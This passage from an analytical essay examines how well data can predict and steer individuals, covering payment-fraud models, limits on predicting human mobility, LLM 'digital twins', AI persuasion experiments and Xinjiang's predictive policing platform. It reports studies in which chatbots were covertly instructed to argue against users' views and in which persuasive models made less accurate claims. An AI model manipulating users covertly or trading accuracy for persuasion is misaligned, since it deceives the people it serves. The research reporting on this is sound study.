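Part of the gain in timing came from calendar information. Without it, the model's accuracy to within a day fell by about 15%. The old method looked for fixed intervals, so it classed a payment on the second Wednesday of each month as irregular, because the gap between payments is sometimes four weeks and sometimes five. The new model splits its probability between 28 and 35 days. The spread of a forecast also indicates how reliable it is. Forecasts with one sharp peak came within a day of the actual date nearly ten times as often as forecasts spread over several months. Wu and Huang point out that once a lender knows when a payment is due, a missed payment is also informative.

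The strongest evidence from live use comes from the payments company Ant International. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test from June to October 2026 that randomly assigned payments to a new model or one of two older ones. The new model combines the histories of the user, the card and the device with a map of connections between accounts. For the first eight weeks, all three models scored payments without blocking any. The 0.5% of payments that the new model scored as riskiest contained 29.8% of all the payments that turned out to be bad, against 7.4% and 16.5% for the older models. Each model could then intervene in 0.5% of payments. The rate of chargebacks, which are payments reversed after a cardholder disputes them, was 28% lower with the new model than with the weaker old one. Over the whole test and all the payment businesses involved, the company's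 loss rate was 38% lower.

### Where the 93% figure comes from

The best-known number in this field comes from *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility* (2010), in which Song, Qu and colleagues estimated that a person's whereabouts are potentially 93% predictable. Their employer, Northeastern University, announced the result under a broader title, *Human behavior is 93 percent predictable, research shows* (2010). But the figure applies only to movement, and it is an upper limit on how often any method could be right, which no method in the study reached.

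Song and colleagues had three months of phone records for 50,000 people, chosen from about 10 million. Each call showed which mobile tower was nearest, and a tower covered about 3 km² on average. They divided the time into hours and asked how uncertain a person's location was in the next hour, given all their earlier locations.

They measured the uncertainty as entropy, in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an entropy of n bits is as uncertain as a choice between 2ⁿ equally likely places. For places with probabilities p, the formula is:

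S = −Σ p log₂ p

Suppose Marta spends half her lunch breaks at the practice, a quarter in a café and a quarter in the park. The entropy of her lunchtime location is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2, or 1.5 bits. The best guess is the practice, which is right half the time.

To get from entropy to accuracy, Song and colleagues used a result from information theory called Fano's inequality. If a person moves between N places with entropy S, no method can be right more often than Π, where:

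S = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(N − 1)

With S = 1.5 and N = 3, the solution is Π = 0.5, which matches the best guess. If the typical phone user had moved at random, their entropy would have been about six bits, equivalent to 64 equally likely places. Their actual entropy was 0.8 bits, equivalent to fewer than two places. Putting 0.8 bits and 64 places into the formula gives a Π of about 0.93.

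The formula gives an exact answer for Marta's lunches only because the café and the park are equally likely. It assumes that all the places other than the best guess have the same probability. If she instead spent 50% of her lunches at the practice, 49% in the café and 1% in the park, the entropy would fall to 1.07 bits and the ceiling would rise to about 75%, but the best guess would still be right only half the time. In a review of the field, *Predictability of Complex Systems*, Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025) explain that this error grows as the remaining probabilities become more uneven. Real people usually have a few favourite places and many they seldom visit.

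Song and colleagues also tried simply guessing, for each hour of the week, the place where the person had most often been at that hour. The guesses were right about 70% of the time on average and about 90% at night. They were least accurate between noon and one and between six and seven in the evening, when people were on the move.

### Smaller areas and actual moves

A tower's area of 3 km² can contain Marta's flat, her practice, a police station and a newspaper office. In GPS data described in a review by Xu and colleagues, shrinking the areas from about 3 km² to 0.15 km² lowered the ceiling only from about 93% to 90%. Song and colleagues had counted every place a person had ever visited as a possible next place, including those too far away to reach in time. A later refinement counted only the places within reach, which lowered the ceiling by more than 30% in some settings, mainly those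 with small areas and short intervals.

Accuracy also depends on the length of the interval being predicted. Someone who is at her desk at ten o'clock is almost certainly still there at five past, so a model that checks every five minutes can score very well by predicting that nobody moves. *From A to B* (2016), which used GPS traces from 604 people in Copenhagen, noted that the limits above 90% came from predicting the next interval of time, and set out to find better limits. *Dynamic predictability and activity-location contexts in human mobility* counted moves instead of hours and found an entropy of about 5 bits, equivalent to 32 equally likely places. For a person with 100 known places, Fano's formula would then put the ceiling on accuracy at about 39%.

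A model that learns from someone's past also can't easily predict visits to places they have never been. In *Understanding predictability and exploration in human mobility*, a study of more than 400 people, first visits and places visited only once were key limits on accuracy.

Some real forecasts are more than 90% accurate. Xu and colleagues' review cites a study of 500,000 phone users in Côte d'Ivoire in which a Markov model reached that accuracy when forecasting people's locations from one day to the next. In another study in the review, combining check-ins from Instagram and Foursquare, an app on which people record the places they visit, did not make people's next location much easier to predict. People used Foursquare for routine stops and Instagram for places they wanted others to see. Combining two companies' records about the same person can therefore make that person's behaviour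 harder to interpret, even though it adds information.

The most recent reassessment, *BER-PEF* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026), compares the theoretical ceilings with the accuracy of actual models. It used Foursquare check-ins in New York and Tokyo, where a model has to pick the next place from nearly 500 possibilities. The best accuracy was 61% in New York and 63% in Tokyo. The researchers also randomised part of the data, in steps up to 90%, to see whether each estimate of predictability would fall as it should. The entropy method's estimates did fall, but they were on average 44 percentage points above the accuracy of the best of three models. The best of the newer methods, which estimate the lowest possible error rate from similar cases in the data, came within about one point of that accuracy.

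That close match doesn't prove that the newer methods have found the true limit, because better information could raise it, as Yan and Rahal argued about life outcomes. In a separate test on the same two cities, giving a model the time and the type of place raised its accuracy from about 36% by three to five percentage points. A phone maker could add messages, calendar entries and searches, which none of these researchers had. A calendar entry for a dentist's appointment would predict a visit to a place the person had never been.

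### What a controller would use

Forecasting the course of someone's life, guessing their next routine act and noticing a departure from routine are different tasks, and success at one is little evidence of success at the others. A model can guess Marta's commute correctly every morning and still be unable to predict whether she will have another child. A bank can notice that a purchase is unusual for her without having predicted it.

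In Visa's experiments, the version of a model that was better at predicting the next city was much worse on abnormal behaviour. Yeh and colleagues trained one version to give every output equal weight, and it scored 20.5% on predicting the next city, against 18.9% for the standard version. On abnormal behaviour, it reached only 18% of the performance of the system Visa was already using, while the standard version reached 212%.

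Preventing an act long before it happens would require predicting how a person's life will unfold, and the evidence for that kind of prediction is the weakest. Routine acts are easier to predict, but predicting them is less useful for control because few are worth preventing. It could help police find someone, though mostly at night, when the person is at home and the police probably have the address. It could also help a government time its actions, such as freezing Marta's account the day before her rent is due.

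Detecting departures from a person's routine is best suited to control, because it requires no theory about the person and can lead straight to a refusal. Ant's system has 250 milliseconds to gather a payment's history, score the payment and decide whether to allow it. Visa already runs a service that approves or declines payments when the cardholder's bank can't be reached, using a model that separates normal from abnormal behaviour.

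Such a system flags many honest payments because fraudulent ones are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent. Out of a million payments, 1,000 would be fraudulent, and a model as good as Ant's would flag 5,000 and catch 298 of the frauds. The other 4,702 flagged payments would be honest, so the model's precision, the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent, would be about 6%. Han and colleagues do not report precision for the live test, but in one of their offline tests the full model's average precision was 3.9%. A payments company can tolerate this because a customer whose payment fails can usually try again or ring the bank, but a state that arrested everyone such a system flagged would mostly arrest innocent people.

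The model also can't identify the reason for a departure from routine. A train ticket to a city where Marta has never been could be for a holiday or a demonstration, or a thief could have bought it with her card. Payment companies can learn to recognise theft because cardholders' reports give them a steady supply of labelled examples. A government trying to identify people travelling to a demonstration would have to supply its own examples.

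A payment company might not need many labelled examples to predict risky payments. In Ant's Hong Kong business, Han and colleagues had only 732 risky payments. They gave a tenth of the labelled data, which would contain about 73 of those, to a model already trained on ordinary payment histories. The 0.5% of payments it scored highest included 28% of the risky ones, compared with 10% for the same model without the earlier training but with all the labels. The pretrained model's average precision was still below 1%.

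People can also learn what such a system detects. In one case, somebody whose payment was rejected tried a different card, then changed both card and device, and succeeded on this third attempt, two minutes after the first. Others made ordinary purchases to build a normal-looking history before misusing the account. Han and colleagues found that their model largely separated these accounts from those where people switched cards, but they do not say how well it separated the accounts with a normal-looking history from those of honest customers.

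## Simulated individuals and personalised persuasion

Card payments and phone locations show what people do and where they go, but not what they think. Researchers have tried to fill this gap with digital twins, which are language models given one person's data and asked to answer questions as that person would. If twins worked well, a company could learn a person's opinions without asking them, and could test arguments on the twin to find the one most likely to change that person's mind.

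### Building and scoring a twin

Park, Zou and colleagues built AI simulations of 1,052 American adults for *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), and revised the study in November 2026 with a newer language model. Each person talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours about their life and views on society. They then took a personality test and filled in the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire that covers politics, religion and family. They also played five economic games for real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with another player.

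To make a twin, the researchers put a person's interview, survey answers or both into the model's instructions and told it to imitate that person. They left out the answers the twin would be tested on. A twin's score on the social survey was the share of questions on which it chose the same answer as the person.

People's answers can change, so everyone took the survey again two weeks later and gave the same answers 79.5% of the time. Twins built from interviews matched 69.4% of the answers, and twins built from both interviews and surveys matched 72.8%.

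Researchers often divide a twin's score by the person's own consistency. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) quotes an earlier version of the study that reported 0.83 for interviews, 0.86 for interviews with surveys, and 0.66 for the economic games. On the same measure, the revised survey scores come to about 0.87 and 0.92. These figures overstate how well the twins predict individuals, because giving everybody the most common answer was right 59.3% of the time and would score 0.75 without using any information about the individual. The best of these twins covered about two thirds of the distance between that baseline and people's own consistency.

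Adding interview and survey data did not improve predictions in the games, the only part of the study in which people acted with money at stake. In the revised version, the average error on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.29 for twins built from interviews and surveys, 0.27 for twins built only from demographic facts, and 0.28 for predicting that everyone would make the average choice. The twins chose more like players trying to maximise their earnings than the real people did.

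When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each interview transcript, their twins' accuracy on the social survey fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Predicting a person's answers doesn't necessarily require a language model. Decision trees scored 72.6% using demographic facts and the person's other survey answers, although they had the advantage of training on other people's answers to the question being predicted.

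### Testing twins on new questions

The main public resource for this research is Twin-2K-500, a dataset that Olivier Toubia and colleagues released in 2025. It contains 2,058 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions on personality, reasoning, economic preferences and other subjects. Its scoring gives credit for near misses:

Accuracy = 1 − (average distance between the twin's answer and the person's) ÷ (length of the scale)

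If Marta answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, they differ by 1 out of a possible 6, so the twin's accuracy is 0.83. The first twins built from the dataset scored about 0.72, or 88% of people's own consistency.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. The same people took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, from opinions of hiring algorithms to willingness to share misinformation, and their twins answered the same questions. The researchers measured accuracy and, for each question, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers. A correlation near 1 means that people who gave higher answers tended to have twins that also gave higher answers, and 0 means no relation.

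| What produced the answers | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| A language model with no personal data | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| The model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| The model with the person's answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Using hundreds of answers in addition to the 14 demographic facts raised accuracy by 0.002, which could be chance. The correlation improved but remained weak. The simulated twins also varied less than the people did on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

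The simulations' errors would hinder a government looking for dissenters, because correlations were lower on political questions and accuracy was lower for people with strong political views than for moderates.

### Why a high score can hide a weak twin

A twin can score well by giving the typical answer to each question. In the invented example below, Marta and two colleagues rate three statements from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree), and a model gives the same set of answers for all three people.

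| Statement | Marta | Jonas | Elif | The model's answer for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| My family matters a great deal to me | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| I enjoy loud parties | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| I would pay more tax for better hospitals | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The model's answers are never more than one point off, and its accuracy is 0.89. For each of the three people, the correlation between their three answers and the model's is at least 0.75, because the model's answers reflect that people value their families more than loud parties. But the model's answers don't show which of the three people likes parties most.

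Suppose that another model answered the party question with 3 for Marta, 5 for Jonas and 4 for Elif. Each answer would be one point out, so its accuracy would be 0.83, below the first model's 0.89 on that question. But it would put the three in the right order, which matters more to anyone trying to pick out a few people from a crowd.

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) found this pattern in four public datasets. In all four, predicting that everyone would give the average human answer to each question was more accurate than using the language models' predictions, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. The models' predictions accounted for between 1.8% and 10.8% of the variation in how far each person's answers departed from the average.

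Ahn and colleagues estimate that 61% of the variation in the departures was stable rather than random, based on questions that people in Twin-2K-500 answered twice. Most of the stable part was specific to particular questions, as with somebody who is careful with money but rides a motorbike. The models recovered about a tenth of this part, while people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58%. Asking someone directly was much more informative than giving a model hundreds of their answers to other questions. Similarly, the most useful fact in the Dutch births contest was whether people said they wanted a child.

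Training a model on people's answers made the simulated population look more realistic but did not make the simulated individuals more accurate. In the data from the 19 new studies, the spread of the simulated answers rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the question-specific variation that the model recovered fell from 4.3 percentage points to 1.7.

### Data that companies already have

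Simulations can do better when the test questions resemble the data. Kinzinger and Hartmann built twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that has run for 41 years. They treat it as a stand-in for the mixed records companies gather through loyalty programmes and repeat surveys. The best version was 78.8% accurate, and the best correlation was 0.59, three times the correlation in the 19 new studies. The held-back questions came from the same survey as the answers the model received, which probably explains much of the difference. Marta's satisfaction with her income, for example, is a good clue to how much she worries about money.

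Newer models still have the problem on the harder dataset. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested several on Twin-2K-500. Most correlations across people were below 0.30, and on about half the tasks the models did no better than chance. They also tended to give the textbook answer. When asked about accepting a vaccine that carries a risk, about 45% of people typically refuse, but only 0.2% to 9.4% of the simulated people refused in the five models for which Zhang and Ma give figures. In separate data from the Covid-19 pandemic, telling the models the date and the recent news barely changed how well they predicted people's answers, which is a poor sign for forecasting how someone would react to a political crisis.

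Internet providers, card networks and phone makers mostly have data that people left behind while doing something else, and usually not a two-hour interview with each customer. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave models people's Facebook posts and had them take a personality test as those people. The posts did not consistently improve the predictions, and adding more text did not steadily reduce the errors. The models often predicted near-average scores for people whose real scores were very high or very low. Two of the four models, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, are old by the standards of 2026, so a current model might do better.

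### Does personal data make persuasion easier?

A company that could not predict Marta's opinions might still be able to change them. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), 820 people debated a human or GPT-4 online, and some opponents were given personal information about the participant. Participants who debated GPT-4 with this information had 81.7% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent than those who debated a human without it. When GPT-4 did not have the information, the odds were 21.3% higher, a difference that could have been chance. The published version, with 900 participants, put the increase with personal information at 81.2%, according to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026).

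If a human opponent had an even chance of persuading someone, these increases in odds would give GPT-4 a chance of about 64% with personal data and 55% without it. Only the difference between those two figures reflects the effect of personal data, and it is imprecise because there were just 150 debates in each condition. Human debaters did no better when they received personal information.

A much larger test found a smaller benefit. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated a statement from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes with a model that was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. Averaged across conditions, opinions moved 9.4 points more than in a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

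They also varied the models to find out what produced the effect.

| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal data | 0.43 |
| Using ten times more computing power to train the model | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Having an open model send the most promising of at least 12 draft replies | 2.32 |
| Using a later version of GPT-4o | 3.50 |

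The personal data were the participant's initial rating and their reasons for it, plus nine demographic and political facts in some versions. No method of using the data added more than one point. People were persuaded by information about the issue, and conversations with more checkable claims persuaded them more. This persuasion came with less accuracy. When the later GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

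A phone maker knows far more than nine facts about Marta, so the experiments do not rule out a larger gain from using her messages or location. But the twin studies give some reason to doubt it, because hundreds of a person's answers did little to help models predict how that person would answer a new question.

Smaller experiments have had mixed results on whether tailoring works. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) tested 407 people in an invented scenario and found that the assistant that did not refer to the user's interests and background was the most persuasive. Tailored appeals for donations raised more than general ones in only one of the two studies in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026). Appeals tailored to the wrong profile did worse than general ones, so a company that confuses Marta with her partner could lose more than it gains from tailoring.

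### Stronger than experts, but not for long

Models can be very persuasive without tailoring. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared them with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for cash prizes, but the models still moved opinions by 4.6 points more. The models wrote replies of about 294 words almost at once, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached against it.

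The effect extended to donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a conversation on another subject, a conversation with a professional fundraiser raised the average gift by 6.6p, and one with Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3p.

Most of the change in opinion faded. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 people about the same issues again five to ten months after their conversations. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the fundraisers nor the AI had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

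### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

In all these experiments, participants had agreed to discuss a chosen topic. A firm that wanted to steer its customers would have to bring the topic up. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this with 3,160 American voters in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot service and gave participants four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It could raise the subject only when the conversation gave it a natural opening, such as a question about jobs or personal finance.

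The openings were rare, and after five weeks only a third of this group had come across the subject. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news and suggested financial topics on the home page, which raised the share to 60% by the end.

The hidden campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Another group used an ordinary assistant and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income, which moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. Treating the answers as votes on a payment of $1,500 a month, Velez and colleagues estimate that the open conversation shifted the vote by 21 percentage points and the hidden campaign by 1 point, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

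Low exposure explains only part of the gap. If the whole effect came from the 60% who encountered the subject, it would average about 0.06 standard deviations among them, still a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. The comparison also favours the open conversation because the researchers measured its effect immediately. If only about 14% of that effect remained after several months, as in the 2026 experiments, it would be 0.05. This is a rough estimate because the topics and people were different.

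Participants came to trust the chatbot a little more in the first four weeks, and a company might hope that familiarity and personal data together would make people easier to influence. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied that combination in *Tailored to you*, in which 992 people asked a model for relationship advice every day for five days. Changes in how close people felt to the model and how useful they found it came mainly from repeated use, whether or not the model had information about them. Personalisation did affect what people disclosed and how they felt about seeking advice, so it might change how much data a company collects even if it adds little to persuasion.

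### Steering or market power

Zuboff cites the phone game Pokémon Go as an example of firms steering behaviour, because its maker charged businesses such as McDonald's for drawing players to their premises. The writer and activist Cory Doctorow replied in *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020) that Zuboff takes the companies' sales pitch at face value. Doctorow argues that much of what looks like persuasion is finding people who already want something, deceiving them, or controlling what they can find, and that tricks exploiting human weaknesses tend to wear off as people get used to them. Doctorow attributes most of the companies' influence to monopoly, and so wants governments to break them up and make it easier for users to leave.

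The small gain from personal data supports Doctorow, because Zuboff's case depends heavily on what firms know about individuals. The effects also fade, which supports him too. But a nine-minute conversation that moves opinion by nine points is more than a sales pitch, and Doctorow wrote before chatbots could hold such conversations. The experiments support a narrower claim than Zuboff's, that companies can temporarily change many people's opinions if those people are willing to discuss the subject at length.

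Market power affects whether they get the chance. In the eight-week test, exposure rose after the researchers changed the news and the home page, which only the owner of a service can do. A US federal judge ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. The judge recorded that Google paid $26.3 billion in 2021 under agreements with browser developers, phone makers and mobile carriers, mainly to be the default search engine. Google evidently placed a high value on being the first option on a phone, even though it already knew a lot about the phone's owner. The owner of a popular model could also decide which positions it will argue for. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that this power would remain even if everybody had equal access to the model.

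Small effects can add up for a company with enough users. On the day of the 2010 congressional elections, Facebook showed 61 million Americans a reminder to vote, usually with pictures of friends who had already voted. This produced an estimated 340,000 extra votes, and Zuboff cites the experiment as evidence that companies can steer behaviour. That many votes could decide a close election. But it is about one vote for every 180 people who saw the message, and Facebook could not have known in advance who would vote because of it.

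## Xinjiang's predictive policing system

About 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live in Xinjiang, a region in north-western China. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines records about residents from many sources and flags people whose records look suspicious for officers to check. Human Rights Watch (2018) first described the platform, using procurement notices that the regional police had posted since August 2016. The supplier was a subsidiary of CETC, a state-owned military contractor. In March 2016, CETC had announced a contract for software to predict terrorism from unusual behaviour. By 2019, the authorities were holding up to a million people in what they call political education camps.

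### Records and alerts

Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) is the most complete account of how the platform works. The organisation obtained a November 2017 copy of the phone app officers use to communicate with the platform, and Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse-engineered it. The investigators had no password and did not connect to the police servers, so they could see which details officers had to enter and which alerts officers could receive, but not how the central system chose people.

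The app linked everything to a person's national identity number. Some records reached the platform automatically from cameras, checkpoints, electricity meters, petrol stations and parcel deliveries. Wi-Fi sniffers collected the identifying addresses of nearby phones and computers. At some checkpoints, "data doors" collected these addresses from the phones of people who thought they were only showing a card or their face.

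Officers collected the rest by hand, entering each person's height, blood type, car colour, relatives, bank and account number. They also recorded whether the person used any of 51 network tools that the authorities considered suspicious, including WhatsApp, Viber and many VPNs, which hide a user's traffic from the internet provider. Marta could have got into trouble just for sending her sister encrypted messages.

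When something looked wrong, the platform sent an officer an "investigative mission" with a form to fill in.

| Record | What caused an alert | Explanations the officer could choose |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity meter | Unusual consumption | New appliances, renovation, farming, tools with no reasonable domestic use, "no explanation" |
| Petrol station, where drivers swipe an identity card | The buyer was not the car's registered owner | Borrowed, bought, rented or hired car |
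| Identity card | The card had stopped appearing in the records | Work elsewhere, school, hospital, criminal detention, political education, "whereabouts unclear" |
| Phone account | Someone other than the registered owner was using it | Lent to someone, opened without the owner's permission |
| Foreign travel | The person had been abroad "too long" | Study, business, tourism, other |

Officers also had a list of 36 "person types" to pay attention to. Some were religious, such as unofficial imams and people who had collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm". Others were people who had more children than the law allowed, seldom used their front door, had given up their smartphone or had recently come back from abroad. The platform also flagged people for their relationships. Someone could be investigated because a relative had opened a new phone account.

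Much of the platform appeared to consist of simple "if A, then B" rules, although the Chinese authorities advertised it as sophisticated. For example, a driver who was not the car's registered owner was to be investigated. Human Rights Watch could not establish how much statistical modelling the central system did. The rules seen in the app are closer to a bank's search for unusual payments than to a forecast of what someone will do, and many have no evident link to violence.

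Officers followed up by visiting homes, questioning relatives and searching phones, then reported whether the police should investigate further. When a checkpoint recognised someone on a list, the app instructed officers to collect information, hold the person for interrogation or arrest them immediately. Alim, a former detainee whom Human Rights Watch gave a pseudonym, could go anywhere for a week after his release. Then an alarm went off as he entered a shopping mall, and police told him to stay out of public places. When he asked whether he should just stay at home, an officer said that would be better.

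### One week in June 2017

In November 2019, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) and its media partners published leaked Chinese government documents known as the China Cables. James Mulvenon, an expert in authenticating classified Chinese documents, told the ICIJ that the leaked documents completely matched official templates. Four of them are short bulletins that the region's Communist Party leadership sent to local officials about the platform.

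The most informative document is the Xinjiang Party Committee's *Integrated Joint Operation Platform Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017), which covers four prefectures in southern Xinjiang from 19 to 25 June 2017. That week, the platform gave local authorities the names of 24,412 "suspicious persons".

| What happened to them | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training", meaning the camps | 15,683 | 64% |
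| "Temporarily unable to be detained" | 5,508 | 23% |
| Placed under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| Criminally detained | 706 | 3% |
| No outcome given | 419 | 2% |

The Irish Times' *China Cables* reports the same totals. The bulletin's figures for the four prefectures add up to 24,612, so the bulletin or its English translation contains an error of 200 people, which is too small to affect the shares much.

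Two thirds of the people flagged lost their freedom within a week. The figures have no category for people whom officers checked and cleared, though the 419 people with no outcome may include some. A bank that flags unusual payments expects most of the customers it flags to be innocent, but these officials seem to have treated a flag as most of the proof they needed. The figures cover one week during a crackdown, which may not be typical.

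The bulletin gives several reasons why officers could not detain everyone. Some people had moved away, some phones were not registered under real names, and some people were using other people's identity cards, including those of the dead. Public officials and university students were "difficult to handle". Officials who turned out to have broken no rules could settle matters with their employer by writing a guarantee, an option the bulletin does not offer to farmers or shopkeepers.

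Party leaders told local officials to go into homes, question people thoroughly and enter anyone they considered unreliable into the platform for continued monitoring. The officials were to choose between criminal detention, the camps, interrogation and lighter controls based on each person's tags. They were to treat people more harshly if they had several tags or belonged to a group whose members had many.

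Two of the other bulletins show how officials searched the records. The Xinjiang Party Committee's *Integrated Joint Operation Platform Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9* (2017) lists at least 4,122 people who had opened and closed an account at least three times with the same identity card since September 2015. The committee's *Integrated Joint Operation Platform Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 2* (2017) identifies 1,535 people from Xinjiang who had taken a foreign nationality and applied for a Chinese visa. A competent clerk with access to the databases could have produced both lists.

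### False alarms and control

Suppose that 1,000 people in a region of 10 million are planning an attack, and that a detector finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. This detector would be far better than Ant International's payment model.

People flagged = 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 9,999,000 = 900 + 99,990 = 100,890

Precision = 900 ÷ 100,890 = 0.9%

Only one flagged person in 112 is planning anything. For half of the flags to be right, the detector would have to flag at most about one innocent person in 11,000, instead of one in 100. Agencies in democracies that buy personal records to look for rare threats face the same limit.

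If the police have to justify each arrest to a court, this detector is nearly useless as evidence, because only 1 in 112 of the people it flags is a planner. It does narrow the search, since planners are 1 in 10,000 of the whole population and the police could concentrate on the 1% who are flagged. A government that accepts false alarms could detain all 100,890 people flagged. It would then hold 900 of the 1,000 planners, along with 99,990 people who had planned nothing. In Xinjiang, such people had no lawyer, independent court or free press to turn to.

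Mass detention also hides the detector's mistakes. A payment company learns that it has blocked an honest purchase when the customer complains. Nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if left alone, so officials can count every quiet month as proof that they detained the right people.

The threat of detention affects people whom the system never flags. Nurmuhemmet, another former resident, told Human Rights Watch that people did not know which apps or websites were unlawful. Many interviewees avoided saying anything of substance to relatives and neighbours or on social media. According to The Irish Times, another leaked bulletin credited the removal of "harmful software" and other strict measures with curbing communication inside Xinjiang and with the outside world. That is the Party's assessment, but it fits what former residents described. Uncertainty about the rules probably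 made the system more intimidating, because people had to avoid anything that might be unlawful.

The calculation also assumes that the government is looking for attackers. Human Rights Watch concluded that gathering information to counter real terrorism was not a central goal of the platform. If the authorities want to find anyone with strong religious beliefs or relatives abroad, such people are common and the records identify many of them directly. Few flags would then be mistakes, and the low precision in the example would no longer apply.

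### Police cameras and later protests

It is hard to measure whether such technology reduces unrest, because police buy more of it where they expect trouble. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) worked around this problem for facial recognition across China. They collected 28,023 procurement contracts that police and other security agencies signed with facial-recognition companies between 2013 and 2019. They measured unrest using 9,267 events from 2014 to 2020 in GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports.

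Unrest led to more purchases. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity typically varies), purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

To study the opposite effect, they used the weather. On a day when people are protesting elsewhere in China, a city where the weather suits a protest is more likely to have one than a city where it does not, and the police do not choose the weather. A statistical method selected the combinations of 18 weather measurements that best predicted unrest, such as thunder on a day with unrest elsewhere. Beraja and colleagues then tested whether favourable weather had a smaller effect in places where the police already had more facial recognition. Their main estimate, with everything in standard deviations, was:

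Effect of favourable weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × police facial recognition

Favourable weather had an effect of 0.92 in prefectures with an average amount of police facial recognition and 0.69 in those one standard deviation above average, a reduction of a quarter. The reduction was more than half where police had also bought high-resolution cameras. Cameras without facial recognition did not reduce the effect.

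They also tested other explanations. Facial recognition bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies outside the security services did not weaken the effect of the weather, so the result probably does not just reflect better-run cities. Past unrest did not weaken the weather's effect either, and accounting for police recruitment barely changed the estimate.

Police purchases, unlike the weather, are not random, so something else that accompanies them could still explain part of the result. In the simplest version of the estimate, the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about half. Only a quarter of the recorded events were protests, and the rest were public demands and threats, such as threats of a boycott. Chinese censorship may have kept some events out of the news, although Beraja and colleagues found similar patterns for protests, demands and threats.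 The main analysis leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments, which account for almost 40% of those in Xinjiang, so it is better evidence about the rest of China than about Xinjiang.

The study also cannot separate prediction from recognition. Police could have used the equipment to identify protesters afterwards, follow known activists or frighten people into staying at home, none of which requires prediction. Beraja and colleagues do not think China's political stability depends mainly on AI.

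### Social credit is something else

The platform is separate from "social credit", a loose collection of blacklists, company records and local experiments that the central government set out to coordinate in a 2014 plan. Much of social credit concerns whether businesses pay their taxes and follow regulations. Some cities have given residents points for good conduct, with rules and rewards that differ from place to place. China has no single national score that decides what each citizen may do, though foreign accounts of Chinese surveillance often describe one and confuse the platform with social credit.

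The part that matters most for individuals is a court blacklist of people who have failed to obey a judgment, usually by not paying a debt. People on the list cannot buy plane or high-speed rail tickets. The penalty follows a recorded act and should end when the person pays. Xinjiang's platform, by contrast, can send police to someone who has broken no law, and that person may not know they have been flagged until an alarm sounds.

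The blacklist is still relevant to the control claim because ticket sellers check the buyer's identity number and can refuse one named person without predicting anything, as a card network does when it declines Marta's payment for a train ticket.

### The system in 2025 and 2026

Repression in Xinjiang has continued. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; China* (2026) estimates that several hundred thousand Uyghurs remain unjustly imprisoned. In August 2026, Human Rights Watch (2026) described ongoing mass surveillance and limits on travel and communication while the authorities promoted an image of normal life. A year earlier, relatives of detainees described their continuing suffering in Amnesty International's *China* (2025). A United Nations assessment had found serious human rights violations in the region three years before that.

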